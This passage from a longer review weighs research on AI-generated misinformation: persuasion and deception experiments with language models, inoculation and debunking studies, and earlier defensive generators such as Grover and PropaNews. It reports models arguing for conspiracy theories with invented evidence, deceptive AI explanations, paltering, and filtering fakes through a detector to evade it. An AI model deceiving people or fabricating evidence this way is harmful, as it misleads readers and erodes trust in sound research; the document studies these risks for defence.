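Giving the models personal information so they could tailor their arguments raised persuasion by only 0.43 points on average, less than many people fear, so it may not matter much that the Missci task specifies no audience. Getting the arguments to people is probably a greater obstacle. The participants were paid crd-workers who talked to the models for nine minutes on average, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have such demanding conversations outside a survey.

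### Do misleading explanations persuade people?

The Missci researchers didn't test whether anyone would believe the premises that the models wrote.

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) gives the closest evidence on belief. In the study, 589 people in the United States rated the truth of 20 news headlines on a scale from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, they saw feedback from an AI system and could change their answer. Some saw only a true-or-false verdict, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3. About half of the feedback was deceptive.

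| Effect on belief (points on the 1–5 scale) | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of a deceptive explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The explanation accounted for only about 30% of the total effect in each column, and the verdict alone accounted for the rest. Similarly, when a study is misread, much of the persuasive effect may come from the citation alone.

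Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest that novelty and emotional content could explain this. Another possible explanation is that people who are already roughly right have less room to move towards the truth than away from it. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it deserves less weight than the figures in the table.

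An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), divided the explanations into logically valid ones, which would guarantee the verdict if they were true, and invalid ones, which would not. Participants believed false headlines less when the deceptive explanation was invalid (regression coefficient −0.35, p = 0.02). Fallacious premises fill the gap in an invalid explanation's logic, so the result suggests that an attacker could make a false claim more convincing by writing them out.

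However, this result doesn't measure that gain. The experiment used only 28 headlines, and the valid and invalid explanations could have differed in ways other than validity. Measuring the gain would require comparing the same argument with the missing step written out and with it left unstated. Writing the step out could also backfire by giving readers a false statement to notice.

Conversations can have larger effects. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked American adults to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. The participants then talked to a model instructed to argue either for or against the theory. In an experiment with 814 people, GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 points when it argued against.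 The sizes of these two effects were not statistically significantly different.

In the next experiment, with 818 people, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Arguing for a theory then raised belief by only 4.55 points, while arguing against it still lowered belief by about 11. The increase was smaller partly because the model did not promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often argued against it instead. When it did promote the theory, the effect was 64% as large as before.

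True statements can mislead people a good deal. In the experiment without the accuracy rule, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 11.5 points, about as much as the average. Costello and colleagues call this *paltering*, the use of truthful statements to create a false impression. Misrepresenting a study works in much the same way, because it attaches a false conclusion to a real finding.

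A further experiment, with 1,272 people, tested four models that were among the most advanced in early 2026. The researchers allowed them to invent evidence but left their normal safeguards in place. These are the results when the models had instructions to argue for the theory:

| Model | Change in belief (points) | Conversations in which the model argued for the theory | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
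| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21.4% | 3.6% |

Claude had the largest effect, though the share of its claims that were false was about half that of Grok or Gemini. This fits the other evidence that a persuasive argument doesn't need to be mostly false. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, so whether a model follows such instructions depends on how developers build it and is not an unavoidable result of its abilities.

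Persuading people to believe the theory had little effect on whether they said they would share it. The proportion of participants willing to post in favour of the theory rose by 8.8 percentage points after conversations with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, but neither increase was statistically significant. Across the four models, conversations against the theory reduced that proportion by 23.9 points. The study measured stated intentions about mock posts, but the results suggest that an attacker who convinces someone of a claim can't assume that person will spread it.

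The new beliefs were also easy to reverse. In the experiment with 814 people, a second conversation that corrected the falsehoods lowered belief by 15.4 points, to slightly below its original level. However, the correction came immediately and reached everyone, which wouldn't happen outside an experiment.

None of these results measures the effect of a single fallacious premise about a study. Conspiracy theories are a different subject, the participants had chosen theories they already half believed, and a conversation lets a model answer objections. Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, a difference of 2.94 points, which implies that the message alone moved opinions by about 7 points. A one-sentence premise would presumably move them less.

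### Does the attacker have the easier task?

On Missci, GPT-4 usually wrote an applicable premise but often misnamed the fallacy. This seems to favour an attacker, who needs a premise that people will accept, over a defender, who has to identify the error correctly.

Part of this advantage comes from the scoring. A defender can quote a false premise and explain why it is false without knowing the term "fallacy of composition". The argument's structure also favours the defender, because an attacker has to defend every premise while the defender only has to expose one fallacious one. But this helps only if the audience hears from the defender.

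Deciding whether there is an error at all is harder. In preliminary experiments for MissciPlus, models reported fallacies in 85% to 99% of false claims, but also in 78% to 99% of true claims. This is probably partly because the models were instructed to identify which fallacies applied, not to decide whether any did. A defender who relied on such a system would often flag sound claims as fallacious.

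An attacker could deliberately use such a model to cast doubt on good research, because it can produce a plausible objection to almost any claim. This may be more valuable to them than supporting false claims. In the experiment by Danry and colleagues, a wrong verdict with a deceptive explanation lowered belief in true headlines by 2.44 points in total and raised belief in false ones by 1.03, though some of the difference may reflect where people's ratings started.

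Mistakes also do less harm to attackers than to fact-checkers. An attacker can discard the premises that sound silly and post the rest, but a fact-checker who publishes a wrong correction may lose the trust of the readers who most need convincing.

### What does a specialised model add?

The word "model" can be misleading here, because Glockner and colleagues mostly gave instructions to general models such as GPT-4, without training them to write fallacies. The small models that Poliakov and Shvai trained only name fallacies, which is of little use to an attacker. The Missci project added worked examples, a list of fallacies and a clear description of the task.

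By late 2026, general models can do most of what an attacker would want. Three of the four models in the last experiment by Costello and colleagues argued for false theories in most conversations, answering objections and supplying evidence, which is much more help to an attacker than a premise and a label.

A specialised model might be more useful to an attacker who can't get general models to do the task, as with GPT-5.2, or who wants to run a small model privately. But training on Missci would not necessarily make a model more persuasive, because its annotators recorded what an argument logically needed, not what readers believed. Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant gain in persuasiveness when they trained open models on about 9,000 of their most persuasive conversations. They did find a gain when a second model, trained on data about people's reactions to predict changes in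 opinion, selected the replies. Missci has no such data. With the second model's help, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

The most plausible advantage of a specialised model is that its output would stay close to a real paper. The text could include the facts that undercut a misreading, with a reason to disregard each one, leaving fact-checkers with few outright falsehoods to point to. Nobody seems to have tested whether a model trained for this would outperform a current general model with access to the same paper.

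Real cases offer little help in judging this. Danry and colleagues mention viral children's videos in which AI-generated explanations present false science, such as the claim that ancient Egyptians used the pyramids to generate electricity. These videos often get millions of views, so false explanations can find an audience, but they aren't examples of someone misusing a real study. Such misuse would be hard to trace to a model, because a post that cites a real paper looks much the same whether its author worked out the bad argument alone or had a chatbot write it.

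## Does explaining faulty reasoning make people harder to mislead?

The case for a model that writes fallacious premises depends on what readers do with them. The model has to state the error correctly, and a reader has to notice the explanation, understand it and stop believing the claim. To be protected in future, the reader also has to recognise the same error in claims on other topics.

Glockner and colleagues cite debunking research to support the idea that explaining faulty reasoning makes people harder to mislead, but their own experiments evaluated only the models' output, not its effect on readers. They envision a system for "passive consumers of social media", unlike earlier educational games, which people have to choose to play. Nobody appears to have shown readers a misrepresented study with the fallacious premise spelled out and then measured what they believed. Existing experiments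 cover related problems, mostly false headlines and misinformation about vaccines or climate change.

### What goes into a correction

A claim often continues to influence people's thinking after they are told it is false. Someone who hears that a restaurant gave a relative food poisoning, and later learns that it didn't, may accept the correction and still avoid the restaurant. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*.

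*The Debunking Handbook 2020* (Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues, 2020) recommends a detailed correction to reduce a myth's influence. The correction starts with the fact, mentions the myth once, explains the fallacy and ends by repeating the fact. The explanation should cover why people believed the myth, why it is wrong and why the alternative is right.

A model built for Missci explains only the fallacy. For hydroxychloroquine, someone would have to add that clinical trials found no benefit. Before the trials reported their results in 2020, nobody could say for certain whether the drug worked, but anyone who had read the 2005 paper could point out that it involved no patients. Explaining the fallacy may be most useful when the facts aren't yet available.

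Lewandowsky and colleagues also advise against technical language, so a plain sentence about cells and people would probably help most readers more than the term "fallacy of composition".

### Giving the facts or exposing the trick

In six online experiments with 1,773 people, two German psychologists compared ways of answering someone who denies established science. Participants heard or read an interview with the denier, about vaccination in five experiments and climate change in the sixth. Depending on their group, they then got either no reply or one in which an advocate for science gave the facts, exposed the denier's technique, or did both.

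In one debate, the denier demanded that a vaccine be 100% safe. The advocate called this an "impossible expectation", because science can't guarantee complete safety for any medical product. Missci has a fallacy class of the same name, so a Missci model should help people write similar replies. However, the denier's argument didn't rest on a misread study.

Across the experiments, the denier lowered people's attitudes towards vaccination or climate action by 0.32 standard deviations and their intention to act by 0.21. Exposing the technique made a difference of 0.31 standard deviations in the advocate's favour on both measures. Giving the facts made a difference of 0.21 for attitudes and 0.33 for intentions. Doing both had no clear advantage over doing either alone.

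The experiments didn't compare corrections with and without the fallacious premise, but their results suggest that stating it could add little once a correction gives the publication context. For example, a fact-checker can say that the 2005 study used cell cultures and that nobody gave the drug to a patient. Many readers would see the problem without being told that the claim assumes that what works in cells works in people. Stating the premise may help more when the gap between the study and the claim is harder to see, as with a biased sample.

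The answer also matters for misuse, because the publication context is of little use to an attacker.

### Warning people in advance

People receive an inoculation before they see the misinformation. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, tested this approach in two experiments on climate change in the United States. They asked participants several questions, including what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming.

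The first experiment had 714 participants. Its misinformation was a mock news article that gave mainstream and contrarian scientists equal standing. The inoculation text described how the tobacco industry had staged a fake debate to confuse the public. Some participants instead read that 97% of climate scientists agree, and others read both texts.

The second experiment, with 392 people, used a real petition in which more than 31,000 people with science degrees rejected the scientific consensus on climate change. Over 99% of the signers had no expertise in climate science. The inoculation used an old cigarette advertisement that cited the approval of 20,679 physicians to explain the use of fake experts.

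| What participants read | Perceived consensus, first experiment | Perceived consensus, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.9% | 54.5% |
| Misinformation only | 63.5% | 44.5% |
| Inoculation only | – | 50.4% |
| Inoculation, then misinformation | 70.0% | 51.6% |
| The 97% figure, then misinformation | 86.1% | – |
| Both texts, then misinformation | 83.9% | – |

Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker conclude that inoculation neutralised the misinformation in both experiments. The averages fit this, but the statistical support is weaker than the conclusion suggests. In the second experiment, the misinformation lowered perceived consensus by 10 points without inoculation and not at all with it, but the difference between these effects narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.069). The result was clearer for strong supporters of free markets, who were the most affected by the misinformation.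 Inoculation largely prevented this effect.

In the first experiment, the 97% figure did much better than the inoculation, but the comparison is somewhat unfair. The researchers asked what percentage of scientists agreed, and participants who saw the figure had just read the answer.

The second experiment also gives some evidence that people can apply a lesson from one subject to another. The inoculation text never mentioned the petition, and its main example was about cigarettes. But participants also read in it that people used similar tactics in the climate debate, which was a strong hint. An ordinary reader who sees a fallacy explained in a post about hydroxychloroquine gets no such hint before seeing the same fallacy in a post about vitamins.

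### Recognising a technique and acting on it

The largest tests of inoculation used short videos. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested five videos of about 90 seconds, each on one manipulation technique. In five experiments with 5,416 Americans, participants watched either one of these videos or an unrelated one, then rated ten mock social media posts, some of which used the technique.

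The table shows how much better the inoculated group distinguished manipulative posts from neutral ones, in standard deviations.

| Technique | Recognising the technique | Judging trustworthiness | Deciding what to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10* |
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
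| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10* | 0.11* |

\* Not statistically significant.

Of the techniques in the videos, only the false dichotomy is also a Missci class, where it is called a false dilemma. The video about it had the largest effects, which is encouraging for teaching fallacies. For every technique, though, the videos improved recognition more than they changed whom people trusted or what they would share, so a reader can learn to recognise a fallacy and still believe the post.

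The effects were also smaller outside the laboratory. Roozenbeek and colleagues ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched one. Within 24 hours of viewing, YouTube showed some viewers a headline and asked which technique the headline used. One headline presented improving schools and tackling street crime as an either-or choice.

Across 22,632 answers, viewers did better than a comparison group that hadn't seen a video. But the overall effect (Cohen's *h* = 0.09) was just below 0.10, the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would be worthwhile. An *h* of 0.09 means at most 4.5 percentage points more correct answers. That could still be valuable for a short video that reaches a million people, but it is a modest gain on a question asked within a day.

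In both the experiments and the YouTube study, the researchers asked people directly about techniques, which nobody does when people scroll through their feeds. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) examined whether training on emotional manipulation carried over to a feed and found only limited benefits. But the American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, mentions a study in which inoculated people liked and shared less misinformation on a simulated platform.

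Misread studies are also harder to spot than a fallacy visible in a headline, such as the false dichotomy about schools and crime. Even a well-trained reader can't see the fallacy in the hydroxychloroquine claim without knowing what the 2005 study involved.

Readers might get into the habit of asking questions about later claims, such as whether the study involved people and whether it tested the same drug. They still have to open the paper or find someone who has read it to get the answers, so passive readers are less likely to benefit beyond the claim being explained.

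Any benefit also fades. Lewandowsky and colleagues warn that even detailed corrections wear off, so debunkers should be ready to repeat them. *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024) notes that the effect of inoculation games decays exponentially unless people do exercises that strengthen their memory. People who scroll past an explanation are unlikely to do such exercises.

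### Does a correction spread the claim?

A correction has to mention the false claim, and people tend to find familiar statements more believable. Someone who first hears the claim that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19 in a fact-check might later remember the claim but forget that it was false. Researchers call this a *familiarity backfire effect*.

*Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) tested for the effect where it seemed most likely, with claims that few people had heard before. Across three experiments with 1,718 people, some participants saw only a fact-check, which repeated each claim and marked it true or false without explanation. The researchers later compared their beliefs with those of people who had seen nothing.

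The first experiment did find a backfire effect after a week, in answers to questions that tested belief indirectly. The second was larger and did not. These are its average belief ratings for the false claims:

| What participants saw | Tested immediately | Tested after a week |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 3.88 | 5.06 |
| Correction only | 2.37 | 3.99 |
| Claim, then correction | 1.92 | 3.82 |

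People who had seen nothing beforehand gave the claims an average rating of 4.29. A week after seeing only a correction, participants believed the claims about as much as that group did. Most of the correction's benefit had disappeared, but the correction had not increased belief in the claims.

The third experiment again found no backfire, even when participants had to memorise a pattern of dots while reading the corrections. Without that distraction, the corrections still reduced belief a week later.

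Later work mostly agrees. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson, 2023) failed to replicate an earlier study in which corrections of vaccine myths had seemed to backfire. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* reports one mixed result, for corrections that participants had reason to distrust. The backfire appeared in participants' open-ended answers but not on rating scales. This could matter for health claims because the people most drawn to health misinformation often distrust official sources.

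Fear of repeating the claim is therefore a weak reason not to explain fallacies. But these experiments repeated only the claim, while explaining a fallacy also repeats a faulty reason to believe it. For example, a reader may learn for the first time how someone could use a cell-culture study to argue for a cure, even though the explanation says that the argument is wrong. Nobody seems to have tested whether people later remember the reason and forget the warning.

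Two results in the table give some cause for concern. The effect of the corrections had largely worn off within a week, and claims shown without a correction became more believable.

### Better judgement or general distrust?

A person can believe less misinformation either by becoming better at telling true from false or by distrusting everything. Researchers use signal detection theory to separate *discrimination*, the ability to tell true items from false ones, from *response bias*, the general tendency to answer "true" or "false".

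Suppose that a reader judges 100 true and 100 false news stories, and then takes part in one of two training courses:

| | True stories believed | False stories believed | Correct judgements | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 40 | 140 of 200 | 1.09 |
| After course A | 80 | 20 | 160 of 200 | 1.68 |
| After course B | 60 | 20 | 140 of 200 | 1.09 |

Both courses halve belief in false stories, so a study that measured only this would find them equally effective. But course B also makes the reader reject 20 more true stories, so the total number of correct judgements doesn't change.

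The last column shows a common measure of discrimination,

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of true stories believed, F is the share of false stories believed, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Before training, d′ is z(0.8) − z(0.4) = 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09. After course B, it is z(0.6) − z(0.2) = 0.25 + 0.84, which is the same.

*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) used a related method to reanalyse five earlier studies of two online games, *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*. In *Bad News*, players learn manipulation techniques by producing fake news. When the true and false items were comparable, players of these games, like students in course B, became more likely to call any item false but no better at telling true items from false ones.

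Four research teams then repeated one of the original experiments with more true posts. In all four repeats, playing *Bad News* reduced belief in false posts, but it reduced belief in true posts as much or almost as much. *Re-examining the bad news game* reports a similar failure with Indian headlines. It also lists an online study, with about 14,000 participants and no control group, in which people did get better at telling true from false. That improvement was 0.17 standard deviations, smaller than the 0.40 shift towards answering "false".

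Larger analyses haven't settled the dispute. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more distrustful overall. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint covering 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, reports the opposite. Inoculation and media literacy training made people more inclined to call information false but didn't improve discrimination, whereas paying people for correct answers did.

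It isn't clear why two analyses of this size disagree. The preprint covers a wider range of interventions, but it reports the unfavourable result for inoculation specifically. Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden, who co-wrote the favourable analysis, also helped produce the inoculation videos. This doesn't make their result wrong, but confirmation by researchers with no stake in the method would be useful.

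Part of the distrust may come from how researchers design these studies. The APA statement notes that scepticism can increase when a study contains more false items than true ones. Participants may reasonably conclude that most of what they see is false. The format of the items may also contribute. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a 2025 meta-analysis, reports that people are more sceptical of headlines that look like social media posts than of plain text.

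Fact-checks, like training, can also make people doubt true claims. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. In the United States and Poland, most of these reduced belief in true claims as well as false ones. The effects in Hong Kong were not statistically significant.

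Hoes and colleagues also tried versions designed to avoid the problem, such as fact-checks that focused on the claim rather than the person who made it. In almost all cases, these did no better. A week later, both the benefits and the harm had disappeared among the American participants.

Teaching people about misread studies would do serious harm if it made them distrust studies in general. A reader who learned to dismiss any post that cites a study would rightly dismiss posts citing the 2005 paper, but would also wrongly dismiss posts citing the Recovery trial, which showed that hydroxychloroquine didn't help patients. Every argument in Missci is fallacious, so anyone teaching with the dataset would have to add sound arguments from real studies. Practice with feedback might also help, since Leder and colleagues found that adding it to inoculation games made people better at telling misinformation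 from real news.

### When AI writes the explanation

In most of the inoculation and debunking research, people wrote the explanations and had time to check them. A system that comments on posts automatically would have neither advantage.

Readers don't seem to reject corrections just because a machine wrote them. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) cites a study in which a correction from an AI system provoked less hostility than the same correction from another person. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) describes two online experiments, one on COVID-19 and one on politics, in which AI explanations generally helped people detect misinformation. The effect depended on whether explanations based on a post's content agreed with those based on its social context. Explanations of content usually deal with a text's wording and sentence structure rather than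 how a claim departs from a study.

The largest effects come from conversations. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o lowered belief in conspiracy theories even when it used only accurate statements. The participants had chosen the theory themselves, and the model could respond to their reasons for believing it, whereas a Missci explanation addresses a gap in the argument that the reader may never have thought about.

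*It Matters How You Say It* also mentions research in which debating with an AI system encouraged more critical thinking than passive prompts did. If this holds for misread studies, the passive readers whom Glockner and colleagues want to reach are the hardest to help. A chatbot that discusses a study with people who ask about it might do more good, but fewer people would use it.

Glockner and colleagues prefer to leave the verdict to the reader. This respects the reader's judgement and may reduce the damage when the model is wrong, but it could also weaken the correction. In the experiment by Danry and colleagues, wrong verdicts affected belief more than the deceptive explanations did. If honest corrections work similarly, an explanation without a verdict would change fewer minds than one with a verdict.

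Wrong feedback can also do a lot of harm. In the same experiment, it sharply reduced belief in true headlines. The researchers had designed that feedback to mislead, but a reader can't easily tell deliberately misleading feedback from an honest mistake.

Even a fairly accurate system could issue many mistaken warnings if most of the claims it checks are sound. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 posts citing a study represent it fairly and 100 do not. A model that wrongly objected to one in ten of the fair posts would issue 90 mistaken warnings and at most 100 correct ones. Readers who trusted the model would stop believing much sound research, and readers who noticed its mistakes might ignore its correct warnings too.

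The system would also have to reach the people most vulnerable to misinformation, whom fact-checks on social media often miss, according to *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*. A model can write explanations faster than fact-checkers can, but that does little to help people who never see them.

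## What did earlier research that generated disinformation for defence show?

Glockner and colleagues justify using a model to write fallacies partly by citing earlier projects that generated false text in order to fight it. The oldest is Grover, a model that a University of Washington team built in 2019 to write and recognise fake news articles. Grover recognised its own articles very well, but only by detecting that a machine had written them. This doesn't help identify misread studies, because a misreading is wrong whether a person or a machine wrote it. A later project, PropaNews, tried to detect disinformation written by people and had much weaker results.

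### A model that writes fake news

In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) used threat modelling, a computer security method for working out how an attack would go before anyone carries it out. They described fake news as a game with two players. The *adversary* writes stories that are viral or persuasive and that look real to both readers and software. The *verifier* sorts stories into real and fake, and can collect any amount of real news but has few fake stories from a given adversary. A platform gets examples when it blocks an adversary's account, but the adversary can then open another.

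To play the adversary, the researchers needed a model they could steer. Grover treats a news article as five fields and learns how probable they are together:

p(domain, date, authors, headline, body).

Grover can generate any field of a news article from the other fields. In one example, the user supplies a news site's web address, a date and an anti-vaccine headline. Grover writes the article, invents an author and then replaces the headline with a more realistic one. Its training data was 120 gigabytes of news from 5,000 sites. The largest version, Grover-Mega, has 1.5 billion parameters and cost about $35,000 to make.

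Paid raters then judged news and propaganda written by people and by Grover, with 100 articles of each of the four kinds. They rated Grover's news below real news, but its propaganda above the original. When Grover wrote new versions of real propaganda articles from their headlines and other details, the average trustworthiness score rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3. The raters judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, which is largely a matter of style. They did not say whether the articles had changed their own beliefs.

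### Why Grover recognised its own writing

For the verifier's side, Zellers and colleagues trained several models on 5,000 machine-written articles and 5,000 real ones. The models then had to say whether a new article was the work of a person or a machine. These are the results for articles by Grover-Mega, where guessing would be right half the time:

| Detector | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
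| Grover-Mega | 1.5 billion | 91.6% |
| Grover-Large | 355 million | 79.5% |
| Grover-Base | 124 million | 71.3% |
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 355 million | 70.1% |
| BERT-Large (Google) | 340 million | 68.0% |
| FastText, a simple word-counting method | 11 million | 63.8% |

The abstract gives 73% for the best outside detector, slightly more than the 70.1% in the detailed results.

Grover's advantage seems to come from the way language models choose words. A model assigns a probability to every possible next word and draws one at random. If it draws from the whole list, it sometimes picks a very unlikely word. The model was trained only to continue human writing, so it continues poorly from its own odd choices, and the text becomes stranger as it goes on.

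The usual remedy is to cut off the unlikely words. A method called nucleus sampling keeps only the most probable words, up to a combined probability of p, and never uses the rest. But people do use unlikely words now and then. Zellers and colleagues put the chance that a human-written text of n words stays entirely within the permitted list at

pⁿ.

With p = 0.96, the chance that a human-written text contains no unlikely words is about 1.7% for 100 words and about one in 700 million for 500 words. An article with no unlikely words is therefore almost certainly machine-written.

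A detector can identify text by its missing unlikely words only if its estimates of which words are unlikely match the generator's. Another copy of Grover makes mostly the same estimates. BERT models language differently, which may be why it did worse. Detection was hardest with p between about 0.94 and 0.98, where the text neither drifts far nor lacks too many unlikely words.

A detector that depends on such traces works less well without access to the generator. As the table shows, the smaller Grovers were much less accurate at detecting Grover-Mega's articles than Grover-Mega itself was. A shortage of examples reduced accuracy more, to around 50% when the detector was trained on only 16 to 256 Grover-Mega articles. Adding articles by a smaller Grover raised it to about 78%.

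An adversary can also use the detector. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes a further experiment in which the Grover team first filtered Grover's articles with the detector. The articles that passed were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them.

### Who could have the model

Zellers and colleagues argued that if generators stayed private, there would be "little recourse against adversarial attacks". In June 2019, they put their code and the smaller models online. Researchers had to apply for the largest model, Grover-Mega, and the team checked applicants' details before sharing it with over 30 research groups.

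In *Why We Released Grover* (The Gradient, 2019), Rowan Zellers gave three reasons for releasing the model. First, the danger was limited for the time being, because Grover's articles were worse than human-written ones, software could detect them, and a propagandist would need a lot of human labour to keep them on message. Second, withholding the model would achieve little, since a serious adversary could afford to train a much larger one. Third, researchers needed the model itself to study attacks and defences. Zellers thought a restricted online version would either fail to prevent misuse or hinder this research.

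The argument about serious adversaries fits poorly with the detection results, because Grover is worst at detecting articles from someone who trains a larger model. Grover-Base was right only 71.3% of the time about articles by Grover-Mega, a model twelve times its size, although Zellers and colleagues wrote that Grover was effective "even when the generator is much larger".

The argument about research needs was stronger, but it relied partly on the generator being the best detector. OpenAI soon found an exception. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report that RoBERTa, a model that isn't designed to generate text, identified the output of the largest GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy and consistently outperformed a GPT-2 detector of equivalent capacity. Training the RoBERTa detector required text that GPT-2 had written,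 but a laboratory can share such text without sharing the generator.

Zellers was not happy with the vetting either, because it took a lot of time and his team had made up the rules alone, so the next group could choose different ones. He suggested that peer reviewers might vote on whether to release a potentially dangerous model. In September 2019, the team dropped the application and let anyone download Grover-Mega. Other large language models were public by then, and the team saw little harm in adding one more. The training data still had an application form, the University of Washington's *Application to download RealNews dataset*, which has fields for the applicant's name, affiliation, job title and purpose.

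OpenAI had handled GPT-2 differently. When it announced the model in February 2019, it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, because it feared uses such as fake news and impersonation. It released the versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. In May, it also published sample text from all four versions so that others could work on detecting generated text.

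OpenAI used the nine months to study the risks and gave four research institutions access under legal agreements. Researchers at Cornell University showed people fake news stories picked from GPT-2's best output. People found the stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time, and those from the two larger versions around 75% of the time, about the same as for real *New York Times* articles.

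Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing. The Grover detector missed most of the resulting text, although it almost never mistook human writing for machine writing. Solaiman and colleagues point out that detecting even one or two posts in a hundred could expose a network of accounts.

OpenAI also watched online forums and found people discussing misuse but no sign that they had acted on it. Solaiman and colleagues add that governments are harder to monitor and several had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. The monitoring therefore can't show whether the delay prevented anything.

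Most researchers outside OpenAI's partner institutions got the larger versions of GPT-2 only when the public did. Approved researchers got the largest Grover model immediately, about three months before the public. Neither restriction lasted long, and two students at Brown University published their own copy of GPT-2 before OpenAI released the full version. Solaiman and colleagues, on the GPT-2 team, accepted that releasing generators could help with defence, but replied to the Grover team that it also enables misuse and that "defenses are not impenetrable".

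### PropaNews and disinformation written by people

Grover generated entire fake articles, but people who write disinformation often falsify only part of an article. *Faking Fake News for Real Fake News Detection* (Huang and McKeown, 2022) examined about 40 human-written articles that spread false claims. More than 55% of them mixed true and false information, typically with only one or two false claims. About a third used propaganda techniques.

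To build their training data, Huang and McKeown started with genuine news articles and had a program pick out the most important sentence in each. They deleted that sentence and used BART, a model that can fill gaps in a text, to write a replacement that fitted the surrounding sentences.

The replacement might simply repeat the original in other words, in which case it wouldn't be false. The researchers therefore used a second model to estimate whether the original sentence, y\*, implied the new one, y′. During training, BART received the reward

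r(y′) = −P(y\* implies y′),

so it did best when the new sentence did not follow from the old one. This reduced the share of unusable replacements from 7.8% to 3.2%.

The researchers also added a propaganda technique to some articles. For an appeal to authority, the model invented a supporting quotation and attributed it to a real expert or to someone named in the article. For loaded language, it inserted an emotional word, so that "clashes" between protesters and police became "deadly clashes". Crowd workers then looked for evidence in trustworthy news sources, and the researchers kept only the fakes that the workers found inaccurate. The finished dataset, PropaNews, has 2,256 articles, half of them genuine.

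Huang and McKeown tested whether detectors trained on this material could recognise human-written disinformation in articles that two fact-checking sites, PolitiFact and Snopes, had reviewed. Each score is an AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random false article as more suspicious than a random true one, so guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | PolitiFact, RoBERTa | PolitiFact, Grover | Snopes, RoBERTa | Snopes, Grover |
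|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles written by Grover | 57.7% | 52.8% | 48.4% | 49.5% |
| PropaNews without propaganda techniques | 61.8% | 52.8% | 52.8% | 50.9% |
| PropaNews | 65.3% | 60.4% | 53.0% | 54.1% |

The abstract reports gains of 3.62 to 7.69 points in F1 over earlier methods, but these numbers are the differences in AUC.

Detectors trained on Grover's articles did little better than chance, and on Snopes they did no better than chance. This makes Grover a much weaker precedent for Missci, whose false claims come from people. Training on PropaNews did help, but a detector with an AUC of 53% or 54% is nearly useless in practice. More data of the same kind would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers added unchecked generated articles, performance improved until the dataset was five times its original size and then levelled off. Huang and McKeown attribute this to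 the remaining differences between generated and human-written fakes.

The propaganda techniques improved results in all four columns, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. An appeal to authority can be a fallacy, so this is the closest these older projects come to showing that generated fallacies are useful for training. Poliakov and Shvai also used their generated fallacies for training.

Huang and McKeown published the articles and the code for the detectors but withheld the generator because they worried that people could use it to produce political lies, false medical information or fabricated evidence for legal proceedings. They also list making harder training data as an appropriate use of the generator, but other researchers would have to rebuild it from the description in the paper to do that.

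### Machine-written is not the same as false

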